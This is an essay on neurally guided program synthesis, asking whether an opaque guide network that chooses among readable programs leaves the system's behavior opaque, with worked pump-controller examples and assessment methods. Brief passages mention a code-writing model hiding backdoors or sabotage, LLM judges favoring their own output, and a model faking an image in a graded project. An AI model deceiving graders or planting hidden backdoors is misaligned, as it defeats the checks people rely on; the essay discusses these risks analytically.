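# Opacity in neurally guided program synthesis: readable programs chosen by an unreadable model

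## What neurally guided program synthesis is, and the objection that its opacity only moves

In program synthesis, a person states what a program has to do, and software called a synthesizer searches for a program that does it. *Program Synthesis*, by Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, defines the task as finding a program "that satisfies the user intent expressed in the form of some specification". According to *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (Solar-Lezama, 2018), the first commercial application was FlashFill, a feature of Excel. The user types a few examples of how a column should look, and FlashFill derives a small program from them and runs it on the remaining rows.

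In neurally guided program synthesis, a neural network decides which programs to try first, because trying every possible program takes too long for all but tiny tasks. The network has learned from earlier tasks which programs tend to work. The resulting program is ordinary code that a person can read, but the network is opaque, meaning that its workings give a human no explanation of why it produces one output rather than another. Critics say that such a system therefore adds no transparency, because the opacity has only moved from the answer to the choice of answer.

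### Language, specification, checker, search

A synthesizer searches for programs in a language that is usually far smaller than a general-purpose one like Python. Solar-Lezama advises making the language expressive enough for the problem "but not much more". In one of his teaching examples, the language for handling lists is so restricted that the shortest program that turns 1, 2, …, 8 into 8, 7, …, 1 correctly reverses any list. Infinitely many Python programs would fit the same example.

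The specification is what the program must satisfy, which can be input-output examples, tests, a score to reach or a formal requirement. The search supplies candidate programs, and a checker decides whether each one meets the specification, either by running it or by proving something about it.

Suppose the program to be synthesized controls a pump that fills a water tank, reading the water level as a whole number and switching the pump on or off. Every program in the language has the form "pump ON if the water level is below t", where t is a whole number from 1 to 100, so there are 100 programs. The specification consists of four examples: ON at level 20, ON at 40, OFF at 80, OFF at 90. The pump must be ON at level 40, so t is at least 41, and OFF at level 80, so t is at most 80. The examples at 20 and 90 rule out nothing further. The passing set is therefore the 40 programs from t = 41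 to t = 80. No two of them behave identically. For instance, the programs t = 50 and t = 75 give opposite orders at every level from 50 to 74.

The guide is the learned model that proposes or orders candidates. In this example, it gives probability 0.50 to t = 75 and 0.30 to t = 50, and splits the remaining 0.20 evenly among the other 98 programs, about 0.002 each. These probabilities are its proposal distribution. The last column below gives the chance that a search returns each program if it draws candidates from that distribution until one passes.

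| Programs | Guide's probability | Checker | Chance of being the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 75 | 0.50 | pass | 57% |
| t = 50 | 0.30 | pass | 34% |
| the other 38 from t = 41 to 80 | 0.078 in total | pass | 9% in total |
| the 60 below 41 or above 80 | 0.122 in total | fail | 0 |

A search that instead tests candidates from most to least probable always stops at t = 75, the first one that passes. The four examples don't favor 75 over 50 or 63, so that choice comes from the guide.

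Solar-Lezama splits the problem of learning programs from examples into two questions, how to find a program that matches the observations and how to know that it is the program one was looking for. He gives the example of a user who wants the factorial function but specifies only that 6 should give 720, which is true of an enormous number of functions. The checker helps find a matching program but can't show whether it is the one the user wanted.

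### Why the search needs a guide

Searching 100 programs doesn't require a neural network. But suppose the controller also reads other gauges, and its program can chain several conditions, each with its own threshold from 1 to 100. The number of possible programs then grows exponentially with the program's length. Two conditions give 10,000 programs, three give a million, and k conditions give 100 to the power k. At a million checks per second, checking every program with four conditions takes under two minutes, six conditions take about 12 days, and eight take about 317 years.

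The number of programs grows even faster with depth of nesting. The class notes *CSE 291* calculate it for a language with one variable and one operator that joins two expressions, which is nearly the smallest possible. A program in this language is either the variable alone or the operator applied to two shallower programs, so the number of programs up to depth d is N(d) = N(d−1)² + 1. Starting from a single program, six rounds of nesting give 2, 5, 26, 677, 458,330 and 210,066,388,901.

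Older search methods cut this down by skipping redundant candidates and by deducing that whole families of programs cannot work. In *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, a survey of the field that joins neural networks to symbolic code, Chaudhuri points out that logical pruning is of limited value when logical requirements do not tightly constrain the problem, and four examples of pump behavior do not. The search therefore follows a guide, which in Chaudhuri's account learns from data to put a probability distribution over programs.

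Guidance takes a lot of computation, though. A later lecture in Solar-Lezama's course, *Learning Distributions and Neural Guided Synthesis*, works out how much for beam search, which builds programs one symbol at a time and keeps only the most probable unfinished ones. With 100 unfinished programs, the system has to run the network 100 times for every symbol. In a few seconds, a simple unguided search can get through millions of programs that really differ from one another. So a guide is worth using only if its distribution is accurate enough to find the target program in very few tries. Such a guide has strong preferences, which are what the critics worry about.

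### What proponents claim for readable output

The argument for producing code predates the current systems. *TerpreT* (2016), which introduced a language for stating synthesis problems, contrasted source code with programs encoded in the weights of a neural controller. A person can inspect, debug and modify source code, but can observe the encoded program only through its behavior on particular inputs. *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis* (2018) made the same distinction in terms that are still used, program synthesis and program induction. It imagined a black-box machine for each, with the synthesis machine returning an explicit program and the induction machine returning a model that only mimics one.

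*Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis* (Nye, Solar-Lezama and colleagues, 2020) pairs a neural proposer with a symbolic checker to learn small artificial languages. In one test, taken from an experiment on people, the learner studies 14 instructions made of nonsense words, each paired with a row of colored circles, and must then carry out 10 new instructions. The network reads the studied examples and proposes a grammar, an ordered list of rewrite rules. The checker runs the grammar on all of those examples, and the system samples new grammars until one reproduces them all.

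This system got 98.75% on the new instructions, above the human average. Without the search, the same approach takes the most likely symbol at each step and returns the resulting grammar unchecked, and it got 37.5%. A network trained to translate instructions straight into circles got 25%. The gap between the first two scores matters for the objection because it means that the checker affects which grammar is returned. As Nye and colleagues note, the search can find a grammar that fits the examples even when it is not the one the network rates most likely.

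They claim that an explicit program, unlike a "blackbox" mapping, can be checked against past examples, and that a correct one keeps working for inputs of any length that follow the same rules. The system's accuracy did not fall on the longer test sequences, while the alternatives' accuracy did. But the checker only establishes that a program fits the examples, and a program that fits them can still be wrong. If two grammars both fit, the network's probabilities determine which one the system finds first, as with t = 75 and t = 50. If no grammar has fit every example when time runs out (30 seconds in these tests), the system returns the one that fit the most, so the user gets a readable program that failed the check.

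Chaudhuri claims that once the learned model is a program, interpreting it "amounts to reading its code step by step" and knowing what the language's basic operations mean. Existing tools for analyzing programs can help, and formal verification is feasible for small programs but mostly not for large neural networks. His main example is a program that labels video of laboratory mice. Roughly, it labels two mice as sniffing each other if either the distance between them or the difference between their accelerations is small. Its accuracy is 0.87, against 0.89 for a neural network doing the same job.

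That is a good trade for a biologist. The example also illustrates the problem, because NEAR, the method that found the mouse program, is neurally guided. NEAR takes an unfinished program, fills the gaps with small neural networks, trains them, and uses the resulting error to judge whether the unfinished program is worth developing further. A biologist can read the finished program in ten seconds but can't tell from it why the search followed that branch.

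### The objection in premises

Laid out in steps, the critics' argument goes like this:

1. The program that the system returns is readable.
2. Many programs pass the checker.
3. The guide picks among the programs that pass.
4. The guide is opaque.
5. So the system's effective behavior is opaque.

"Effective behavior" means what the whole system does across tasks, including which program it selects for each.

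Premises 1 to 4 are factual claims about a given system, and any of them can be false. If the pump's specification also included the examples ON at 74 and OFF at 75, t = 75 would be the only program left for the guide to choose. If the search instead tried all 100 programs and always returned the lowest threshold that passes, it would return 41 however the guide ranked them. Guides play quite different roles in different systems, so nobody can settle for the field as a whole whether the guide affects the result. A guide can also be something other than a neural network, such as a short table of frequencies that anyone can look up.

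The disputed part is the step to line 5. That step does not depend on premise 1, the readability premise, so the inference would be exactly as good or bad without it. Critics include the premise as a concession, to say that even a perfectly readable program would not answer their objection to the system.

No published work appears to state the whole argument. Parts of it are in print, but most are weaker than the full objection, so they are worth attributing exactly.

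The closest recent work is *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026). It observes that explanations drawn from the symbolic part of a hybrid system accurately describe the explicit reasoning but do not explain how the network arrived at the symbols it supplied. The paper discusses networks that turn raw input, such as an image, into symbols on which explicit rules then operate. The observation could easily extend to networks that choose among programs, but the paper does not discuss them. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) makes a similar observation about NLProlog, a hybrid theorem prover whose proofs consist of readable steps but whose scoring of text similarity within each step is opaque.

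*Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2024) goes further and claims that interactions between the neural and symbolic parts make the black-box problem worse than in a purely neural system. Critics who cite this claim should also mention that the paper expects formal explanation to benefit from the division of labor, since the neural part then has a smaller and more focused job.

Other complaints apply to program synthesizers in general, including those with no learned component. *Generative Explanations for Program Synthesizers* (2024) says that synthesis techniques "remain algorithmic black boxes" that guarantee the code meets its specification but tell the user nothing about how it works. *Interpretable Program Synthesis* says that most synthesizers give users no way to reason about why an attempt failed, so people guess at a better specification or start over.

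### Is the program readable?

Critics usually grant the readability. In at least one prominent case they would be granting too much.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues presented FunSearch in *Nature* in December 2023. It uses a large language model to write candidate programs and an evaluator to score them. One of its tasks was online bin packing, where a program must place items that arrive one at a time into as few bins as possible. Its creators wrote that FunSearch's programs "tend to be interpretable". *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) examined the bin-packing programs in detail to test that claim.

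One of the programs, c12, is a series of if-then rules, and the researchers could work out its behavior from the code. It puts an item in a bin if that would leave almost no room. Otherwise, it looks for a bin that would still have plenty of room, and avoids those in between. Ten of its lines never affect what it does.

Another program, c14, is only a few lines long, but one line subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin next to it in the list, and they report that they could not interpret the program past that point from the code alone. They then compared c14 item by item with a standard rule and found that it tends to open a new bin whenever the standard rule would leave less than about 20 units of free space, a threshold that appears nowhere in the code. They say a complete black box would have required the same work. They then wrote their own two-parameter rule on the same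 principle, and it used slightly fewer bins on average than either program on the distributions for which FunSearch had evolved them.

Their test, taken from earlier work on interpretability, is whether a user can correctly and efficiently predict the method's results. The pump program passes easily and c14 does not, though both are short and legible. So premise 1, like the other premises, needs checking for each program. But c14 would be just as obscure if a person had written it or an exhaustive search had found it, so its obscurity is no evidence about the guide.

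### A different argument about the size of learned models

A series of exchanges on LessWrong, a web forum with much discussion of AI safety, debates whether symbolic systems are more interpretable than neural networks at all. The same distinction separates these exchanges from the objection, which they are easy to mistake for but mostly don't address.

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), John Wentworth discusses a small causal diagram in which season affects rain and sprinkler use, and these wet the sidewalk. He argues that the diagram looks transparent because of its labels, which the mathematics never uses. If we replace "sprinkler" with a random string, the model behaves identically, but the reader no longer knows what that node stands for. Working out what it stands for in the world is then the same problem as working out what a neuron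 stands for.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, agreed with the point but thought the title too strong. In his view, what matters is how many unlabeled parameters each approach needs for the same job. A symbolic model with 5 is plainly easier to interpret than a neural network with 5,000, but if the figures are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is interpretable in any useful sense.

In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (April 2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argues that the difficulty comes from the subject matter. Any model that predicted human text as well as GPT-4 would have to encode an understanding of the entire world, so it would be hard to interpret even if it were not made of matrices. Byrnes raised the concern in November 2024 under Mayer's post *Goal: Understand Intelligence*. Mayer hoped to design a learning system from algorithms that people understand, and Byrnes replied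 that such a system would still fill up with entries like "ENTITY 92852384 implies ENTITY 8593483 with probability 0.36". Mayer countered that even this would be progress, because people currently do not understand the internal structures of neural networks at all. Byrnes later compared an image classifier with 100 million weights to one with 5 million lines of Python and a million nonsense variable names, and said that the Python was less inscrutable, but not by much. Mayer answered that it is easier to prove things about discrete code than about a network, and that one could try to rewrite such code into a form that people find clearer.

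This bears on premise 1, and it is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to scale readable programs up to everything a large neural network can do. It does not affect the objection about guides. An unguided search could in principle produce those 5 million lines, and Byrnes's complaint would still apply in full. The pump controller, by contrast, is a single line with one labeled variable and one number. It is far from an inscrutable data structure, but we still don't know why the number is 75.

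### The disputed step

Suppose all four premises hold for the pump, whose controller has a threshold of 75. An operator can say what the pump will do at every level and can explain any particular action. For example, the pump came on at level 60 because 60 is below 75. But nobody can explain why the threshold is 75 and not 50. A critic will add that the system may be used for more than one tank. If it is given four new examples for a second tank, the operator cannot say beforehand which threshold it will install.

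The conclusion in line 5 conflates the opacity of a program's selection with the opacity of its conduct. An opaque guide makes the selection opaque wherever the guide does the selecting, but it does not follow that the selected program's conduct is opaque, and in the pump's case it plainly isn't. Which of the two a judge should care about depends on the system, above all on whether people read a program once and then keep it, or the system writes a new one for every task.

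The closest thing to a debate over this step is also on LessWrong, in the comments on Joar Skalse's *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* (2023). Skalse proposed having an opaque language model write an interpretable program, such as an expert system for medical advice, and then relying on the program alone. He reasoned that one can trust a proof without trusting the mathematician. A commenter asked how anyone would first check that the opaque model was safe. Skalse answered that in theory nobody has to if they can verify what it writes, but he conceded that in practice one must at least be able to get the model to write the code "without hiding any trojans or backdoors that you are not able to detect".

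How much that concession matters depends on the language and the checker. A program in the pump language has no room for a hidden backdoor, so the worst a hostile guide could do is pick the most damaging threshold between 41 and 80. A medical expert system with thousands of rules leaves much more room for sabotage.

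## Finding where the neural network makes the decision

Whether the guide affects the result depends on where it acts, so an assessment can start by following one task through the system. The assessor lists every step between the specification and the returned program, and marks each step that uses a learned model's output. The pump task has only one such step, in which the guide orders the 100 thresholds.

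In published systems, learned models order the search, prune branches from it, write candidate programs, rank the programs that pass, or judge success in place of a checker. One system can use learned models at several of these points, and a reader can't tell which from the label "neurally guided".

### Ordering the search

*DeepCoder* (Balog, Gaunt and colleagues, 2016) trains a network to predict from input-output examples which functions a program will need. The programs process lists of whole numbers, in a language with 34 building blocks such as SORT, REVERSE, FILTER and "multiply by 4". In one example the input is −17, −3, 4, 11, 0, −5, −9, 13, 6, 6, −8, 11 and the output is −12, −20, −32, −36, −68. The program keeps the negative numbers, multiplies them by 4, sorts them and reverses the result. The output contains clues to these steps, since its numbers are all negative, divisible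 by 4 and in decreasing order. From five such examples, the network gives each building block a probability of appearing in the program.

A conventional search then uses these probabilities. In the simpler version, whenever the search extends an unfinished program, it tries the most probable functions first. The stronger version, "sort and add", starts with a small set of the most probable building blocks and tries the programs it can make from them. If none fits, it restarts with a larger set. Balog and colleagues make the simplifying assumption that search time grows as C to the power T, for programs of T steps and C available functions. On that assumption, searching for a four-step program takes 1,296 units of time with 6 building blocks and about 1.3 million with all 34.

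A bad prediction in this role delays the search, but the search still reaches the right functions if it runs long enough. Balog and colleagues give this as a reason to search instead of trusting a single prediction from the network.

Like Solar-Lezama, they separate finding a program that fits the examples from choosing among those that fit, which they call the ranking problem, and they work only on the finding. But a system that returns the first fitting program it finds also solves the ranking problem by default. If some program made from the six most probable building blocks fits the examples, sort and add returns it without trying any program that needs the seventh. The network therefore ends up choosing between fitting programs, although nobody designed it to.

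### Pruning branches

PROSE is a Microsoft framework that learns programs from examples and has shipped in Excel. It works backwards from the desired output. If a program must build "Y.L" by joining two pieces of text, the first piece must be "Y" or "Y.", and each possibility leaves a smaller problem for the second piece. Each rule of the language that could apply adds a branch to the search, and exploring every branch can take several seconds on complex tasks.

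In *Neural-Guided Deductive Search for Real-Time Program Synthesis from Examples*, Vijayakumar, Batra and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict the score of the best program in each branch. To save time, a controller uses these predictions to decide which branches to skip. The version they feature explored about half the branches that PROSE explores.

Vijayakumar and colleagues point out that if the search followed only the top-scored branch each time, one mistake anywhere along the path would remove the wanted program. The user might never learn that the program existed without supplying another example. The paper's controller also explores the next branch if its predicted score beats that of the worst program already found. It still makes mistakes. In one reported case, the input was a line of four map coordinates and the output was the first of them, so the intended program extracts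 a piece of the input. The network scored the joining branch much higher, apparently because punctuation in the output is a strong signal for joining. The search explored only that branch and returned a program that picks out characters by fixed position, which passes the example but fails on similar lines of other lengths.

Each system saw one example per task, and the program it returned had to be right on all the others. On 73 test tasks, the pruned search got 68.49% and full PROSE got 67.12%, a difference of one task. But on a separate validation set, the same pruned version got 63.83% and PROSE got 70.21%. Because that version was chosen for its test results, the validation figures are a reason to doubt that pruning preserves accuracy. Pruning gave an average speed-up of 1.67 times on tasks that take PROSE more than half a second, and 12 times on one of them.

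They also attached DeepCoder's style of prediction to PROSE. With one example per task, this combination was even faster, but it cut off branches containing correct programs in 65% of tasks. In DeepCoder's own sort-and-add search, the same mistakes would only have delayed finding those programs. So an assessor has to know how the search handles low probabilities as well as where they come from.

### Writing the candidates

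In both of those systems, the programming language fixes in advance which programs are possible. In FunSearch, which produced the bin-packing programs c12 and c14, a language model writes ordinary code instead. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) calls this procedure evolutionary.

Google DeepMind's later system AlphaEvolve works along the same lines. The user describes the problem in ordinary language and supplies a starting program, often a naive one, and an evaluator that scores programs. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, the system cannot modify the user's scoring function. It then repeats a cycle, which *ThetaEvolve* (2025) lays out in detail:

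1. The system samples earlier programs from a database and assembles a prompt from them, their scores, a description of the task and instructions for editing code.
2. A group of language models responds with edits to one of these programs, the parent.
3. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it.
4. The program enters the database with its score. The database ranks its contents by score or diversity and deletes some of them when it is full.

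*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a stricter last step, in which only top-ranked correct programs go back into the database.

The language models act only in step 2, but their influence accumulates because the programs they write in one round become material for the next round's prompts. The evaluator can reject a poor program but can't write a better one. As *ThetaEvolve* notes, AlphaEvolve's developers found that advice in the prompt can significantly change the final performance, so an assessor should keep the exact prompt text along with the code. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* mentions runs stuck in unproductive loops where the score may creep up by chance, so a rising score isn't always progress.

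The final choice in such a system can still be explicit. If the developer returns the highest-scoring program in the database, anyone can verify that it has the highest score, and enough fresh tests can bound the chance that a bad program was accepted, whichever model wrote it. But nobody can list all the programs that the models might have written and didn't.

If a language model writes a pump controller in Python, it is no longer limited to 100 thresholds. It could write a program that switches the pump on below level 75 by day and below level 60 at night, which would pass all four examples. Restricting the language would rule out this program before the search began.

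### Ranking the programs that pass

Vijayakumar and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 10^20 programs in FlashFill's language can match a specification of one to three examples. Systems like FlashFill therefore collect many matching programs and use a ranking function to choose among them.

One of their specifications turns "alice liddell" into "al" and "bob ong" into "bo". A program that takes the first two letters of the input fits both examples, and so does one that takes the first letter of each word. Given "grace hopper", the first program returns "gr" and the second returns "gh". The checker accepts both programs, so the ranking function determines which one the user gets.

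Balog and colleagues describe a common fixed rule for choosing among programs that fit: return the shortest one. FlashFill instead learns its ranking function from tasks for which the developers know the right program. The learning procedure adjusts the scores until the right program scores higher than the others that fit. The ranking function therefore counts as a guide here, although it need not be a neural network. Some of what it measures is easy to understand. For FlashFill, Vijayakumar and colleagues mention a penalty for overly specific text patterns and preferences for simplicity and for programs that return fewer empty results.

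The system therefore has two learned models. The neural network tries to predict the ranking function's scores before the search has built the programs, and it can only remove options from the search. The ranking function makes the final choice, so someone who examined only the network would miss it.

### Judging success in place of a checker

No test can check whether a chart is clear or whether a client will like a design, so developers sometimes have a language model judge the output. In the other four roles, a checker limits the damage, because the worst the network can do is return a bad program that passes or no program at all. That safeguard is missing when a network is the judge, because a program passes whenever the network approves it.

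Such judges are known to favor their own output, a defect called self-preference. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

AlphaEvolve's database starts with a program that the user supplies. If the model that writes the edits also judged them, self-preference would tend to make it favor its own edits over the user's program, even when they made the program worse. AlphaEvolve avoids this by having an evaluator run the code.

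A judge can also be wrong about absolute quality while getting the order roughly right. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an automated judge for freelance projects such as floor plans and animations. The judge opens the AI's work and a professional's work and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The developers tuned it on older models until its overall acceptance rate matched that of human judges, about 3%. Then they applied it to two newer models:

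| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still placed the newer models well above the older ones, and its ranking correlated at 0.90 with the human ranking. That may be good enough for a search that only has to pick the better candidate, although ranking whole models is easier than ranking two similar programs. It isn't good enough for deciding whether to install a program. For example, GPT-5.5 faked a picture of a bathroom with an image generator in one project, and catching the fake meant opening the 3D file and inspecting its geometry, which a judge that operates the software poorly won't do.

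The judge's errors were largest on models that were not included in its tuning. A synthesizer that improves with use keeps producing candidates unlike those used to tune the judge, so a judge that was accurate at launch needs to be rechecked against human judgments.

### DreamCoder, a mixed case

DreamCoder uses a neural network to order its search and a separate, explicit formula to score the programs it finds. It is useful to trace because the network has less influence on a single task, and more influence across many tasks, than it first appears to.

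Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, applied the system to list processing, text editing, drawing and other kinds of task. It keeps a library of functions, which starts small and grows. The library defines a prior, meaning a probability for every program before the system looks at any examples. The prior is higher for programs that are short when written with the library's functions. Separately, a neural network that they call the recognition model looks at the examples for a task and gives its own probabilities. A task then goes through these steps:

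1. The recognition model reads the examples and assigns probabilities to programs.
2. The system generates programs in decreasing order of those probabilities.
3. It runs each program on the examples and discards those that fail.
4. Of the programs that pass, it stores the five with the highest posterior probability.

The posterior in step 4 is the probability of a program ρ given the task x and the library L. Up to a constant factor, it is

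P[ρ | x, L] ∝ P[x | ρ] · P[ρ | L].

The first factor on the right measures how well the program explains the task, and the second is the prior. For input-output examples, the first factor is 1 if the program reproduces them and 0 if it doesn't. All passing programs therefore tie on the first factor, so the prior alone determines their order. The network's probabilities don't appear in the formula, so they don't affect which of two passing programs scores higher. They do affect which programs the search finds before time runs out.

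Between rounds of tasks, the system goes through two phases that Ellis and colleagues compare to sleep, one of which trains the network. Half of the training tasks are ones the system has solved, and the other half are ones it invents by running random programs from the library. In both cases the network learns to predict the program with the highest posterior. So, to the extent that training succeeds, the program that comes first in the search is also the one that the explicit formula would score highest.

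In the other phase, the system rewrites the programs it has found to expose shared parts, and adds a part to the library if doing so shortens the whole collection. For example, if one program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts one from every number, the system can extract a general function that applies a given operation to every element.

This phase gives the network a second, slower influence, because the network helps find the programs that shape the library, and the library defines the prior. When Ellis and colleagues removed the network, the system built shallower libraries, with fewer layers of functions built on earlier functions. The prior remains explicit, and a person can read every function behind it, but after many rounds it partly reflects which programs an opaque network happened to find. Tracing one task with the library held fixed will not reveal this influence.

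The library also greatly affects which programs the search can find. One learned function returns the nth largest number in a list, and DreamCoder uses it to build a sorting program with five function calls, which it finds in under ten minutes. The same program needs 32 calls when written with only the starting functions, and a brute-force search would take more than 10^72 years to find it. On drawing and tower-building tasks, versions lacking either the network or library learning solved at most 60% of new tasks, while the full system solved nearly all of them. For many tasks, then, the search would find no programs for the explicit formula to score if the network were removed.

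### What a search budget guarantees

How much the guide's order matters depends on the search budget, which is the number of candidates the system can try. Suppose the system tries each program once, in decreasing order of guide probability. If a program has probability p, every program tried before it has probability at least p. The probabilities add up to at most 1, so at most 1/p programs, including this one, can have probability at least p. The program is therefore among the first 1/p tried.

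A search with a budget of B programs is certain to reach any program with probability 1/B or more. Whether it reaches a less probable program depends on how many others rank above it.

The guarantee weakens quickly as programs get longer. Suppose a program takes 20 choices to write, and the guide gives each right choice a probability of one half. The program's probability is then about one in a million, so a search that checks a million programs per second is sure to reach it within just over a second. If the guide gives each right choice a probability of one tenth, the program's probability is 10^−20, and the same search could take about three million years to reach it.

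Fijalkow, Lagarde and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Neural Program Synthesis with Distribution-based Search*, study the average number of tries instead of the worst case. They assume that the wanted program is drawn at random from the guide's distribution, meaning that the guide's probabilities are right. No method then needs fewer tries on average than testing each program once in decreasing order of probability. Their algorithm Heap Search follows this order exactly, whereas DeepCoder's sort and add follows the network's order only roughly.

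Their formulas can be applied to the pump, whose guide gives probability 0.50 to t = 75, 0.30 to t = 50 and about 0.002 to each of the other 98 thresholds. Trying the thresholds in decreasing order of probability takes 11.4 tries on average. Drawing them at random from the guide's distribution, with repeats allowed, takes 100, which is worse than the 50.5 needed to go through the list in random order without a guide. The average is 100 because a program with probability p needs 1/p draws on average and is the wanted one with probability p, so each of the 100 programs adds exactly 1. In an infinite language, the same sum is infinite. Fijalkow and colleagues prove that the best method of repeated sampling is to draw in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities, which takes about 32 tries for the pump.

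Language models normally sample candidates instead of listing them from most to least probable. A program with probability 1/20 is certain to be among the first 20 in an ordered search, but 20 independent samples miss it 36% of the time. In AlphaEvolve, the probabilities also change every round as the prompts change, so no single list of probabilities describes the whole search.

Fijalkow and colleagues note that their methods stay sound and complete when the network's predictions are inaccurate, though they may take longer. A sound search returns only programs that fit, and a complete search eventually reaches every program. But a search with a fixed budget may stop before it reaches the intended program, leaving the user with another program or none.

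In the pump example, suppose we replace "return the first threshold that passes" with a fixed rule, "return the lowest threshold that passes among those tried". With a budget of 100, the rule returns t = 41 under any guide. With a budget of 20, the guide determines which 20 thresholds the software tries. It starts with the two thresholds with the highest probabilities, 75 and 50. The other 98 have equal probabilities, so suppose the software tries them from the lowest up, which uses the rest of the budget on 1 to 18. Only 75 and 50 pass, so the rule returns 50.

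Now suppose a second guide puts 0.50 on t = 60 and 0.30 on t = 78 and treats the rest equally. The answers compare as follows:

| Budget | Answer with the original guide | Answer with the second guide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 60 |
| 20 | 50 | 60 |
| 40 | 50 | 60 |
| 100 | 41 | 41 |

The selection rule is the same in every row and anyone can read it, but at a budget of 20 the answer also depends on the guide and on how the software breaks ties. If the software broke ties at random, there would be an 85% chance that at least one threshold from 41 to 49 was among the 20, and the rule would then return one of those instead of 50.

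### Swapping the guide or raising the budget

Based on the table, an assessor can test a real system by running it on a set of tasks, running it again with a different guide or a larger budget and everything else unchanged, and recording how often the selected program's behavior changes. The assessor should compare behavior on a wide range of inputs, because two programs with different text can do the same thing, and should count tasks that end with no program separately. If the system samples at random, the assessor should also rerun it with the same guide, since some answers will change by chance.

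The right substitute for a network depends on its role. If the network orders the search, the assessor can retrain it from a different random start, give every program equal probability, or use a readable guide instead. If it prunes the search, the assessor can turn the pruning off. The assessor can replace a language model that writes code with another language model, and a learned ranking function with a rule that picks the shortest program. If the network acts as a judge, people should regrade a sample of its verdicts, as the Center for AI Safety's developers did.

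If the answers change, the guide was selecting among passing programs on those tasks. Unchanged answers are weaker evidence that it wasn't, since two networks trained on the same data can agree because they share a bias. A larger budget can also fail to reveal the guide's influence. For the pump, doubling the budget from 20 to 40 leaves the answer at 50, because the original guide doesn't try t = 41 until its 43rd threshold. Trying every program gives the strongest evidence, but this is rarely possible for anything larger than the pump.

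Published comparisons come close to this test but usually measure scores. Vijayakumar and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without pruning, and accuracy on the test set differed by one task. The two versions could have returned equivalent programs on 72 tasks, or pruning could have fixed ten tasks and broken nine. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (2026) compares ways of organizing a language-model program search and repeats the comparison with other models. On its benchmark, five search methods scored within 175 points of one another with GPT-5.2 and within 42 with Gemini 3 Flash. Two searches with equal scores can return programs that behave quite differently, as t = 50 and t = 75 do even though both satisfy all four examples. Detecting such differences requires running the selected programs side by side on inputs that the specification doesn't cover.

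## Measuring how much choice the specification leaves to the guide

Swapping the guide can miss a bias that both guides share, so an assessor can also measure how much choice the specification leaves to the guide. This amount depends on the language, the specification and the checker, so it is the same for any guide. The assessor counts the behaviorally different programs in the passing set and takes the base-2 logarithm of that count to get the remaining choice in bits. A single behavior leaves 0 bits, and each doubling of the count adds one bit.

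### Why examples leave so much open

An example fixes the output for only one input. Suppose the tank's gauge reads whole numbers from 0 to 99. The four examples fix the pump's order at four levels. If the controller can take any form, the other 96 levels allow 2^96 behaviors, or 96 bits. The one-threshold language cuts this to 40 behaviors, or 5.3 bits, so it rules out far more than the examples do.

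*Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a user, Alice, who wants to blur every face in her photo collection except her own. She edits one photo as an example. The program she wants fits this example, but so do a program that blurs everyone who isn't smiling and one that blurs everyone who isn't blonde. The paper's experiments cover 157 tasks in image editing, image search and the reshaping of tables and other data. After two examples per task, an average of 390 programs still fit. In 73% of pairs, the two programs behaved differently on some input. In the other 27% they did not, which is a reason to count behaviors instead of programs.

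Choosing the shortest program that fits doesn't narrow down the pump's 40 programs, because they are all the same line with a different number. A ranking learned from solved tasks can help, as an early experiment shows. In *Learning to Infer Graphics Programs from Hand-Drawn Images* (Ellis, Ritchie and Tenenbaum, 2017), a neural network turns a hand-drawn diagram into several candidate lists of drawing commands, and a synthesizer finds a short program for each list. A learned prior then scores the programs on simple features such as size and number of loops, and the system combines this score with the network's. If the network misclassifies one line in a regular pattern as an arrow, the prior can correct the error, because a pattern without exceptions takes a shorter program.

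On 100 drawings, the prior raised the share of correct first choices from 63% to 67%, out of a possible 70% with perfect reranking. But it also introduced some new mistakes. A preference for tidy programs presumably fails when the person meant to draw something untidy, and the drawing doesn't show whether that was the intention.

### The pump in bits

A threshold of 75 keeps the pump on at levels 70 to 74. Suppose the operator considers that unsafe and adds a requirement that the pump be OFF at level 70 or above, which limits t to at most 70. Later the operator adds a fifth example, ON at 60, which requires t to be at least 61. The table shows how much choice remains at each stage, along with the guide's probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1 over the programs that still pass.

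| Specification | Passing thresholds | Remaining choice | Most probable under the guide | Entropy of the guide's distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| four examples | 41 to 80 (40 programs) | 5.3 bits | t = 75, with 57% | 1.8 bits |
| also OFF at 70 or above | 41 to 70 (30 programs) | 4.9 bits | t = 50, with 84% | 1.4 bits |
| also ON at 60 | 61 to 70 (10 programs) | 3.3 bits | none, 10% each | 3.3 bits |

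The last column is the entropy of the guide's distribution, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability:

H = Σ p · log₂(1/p).

In the second row, the guide originally gave a probability of 0.30 to t = 50 and about 0.002 to each of the other 29 safe thresholds, for a total of 0.359. Dividing by that total gives 0.835 for t = 50 and 0.0057 for each of the others. The entropy is therefore (0.835 × 0.26) + (0.165 × 7.46), or about 1.4 bits, compared with 4.9 bits for an even choice among all 30. The guide's choice is about as unpredictable as an even draw from fewer than three programs.

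The safety requirement lowers the remaining choice by only 0.4 bits, yet it removes the program that the guide was most likely to return. A count of programs doesn't show which ones are dangerous, so an assessor can't use it to measure risk. The guide still chooses the program under the requirement, but its likely answer changes from 75 to 50.

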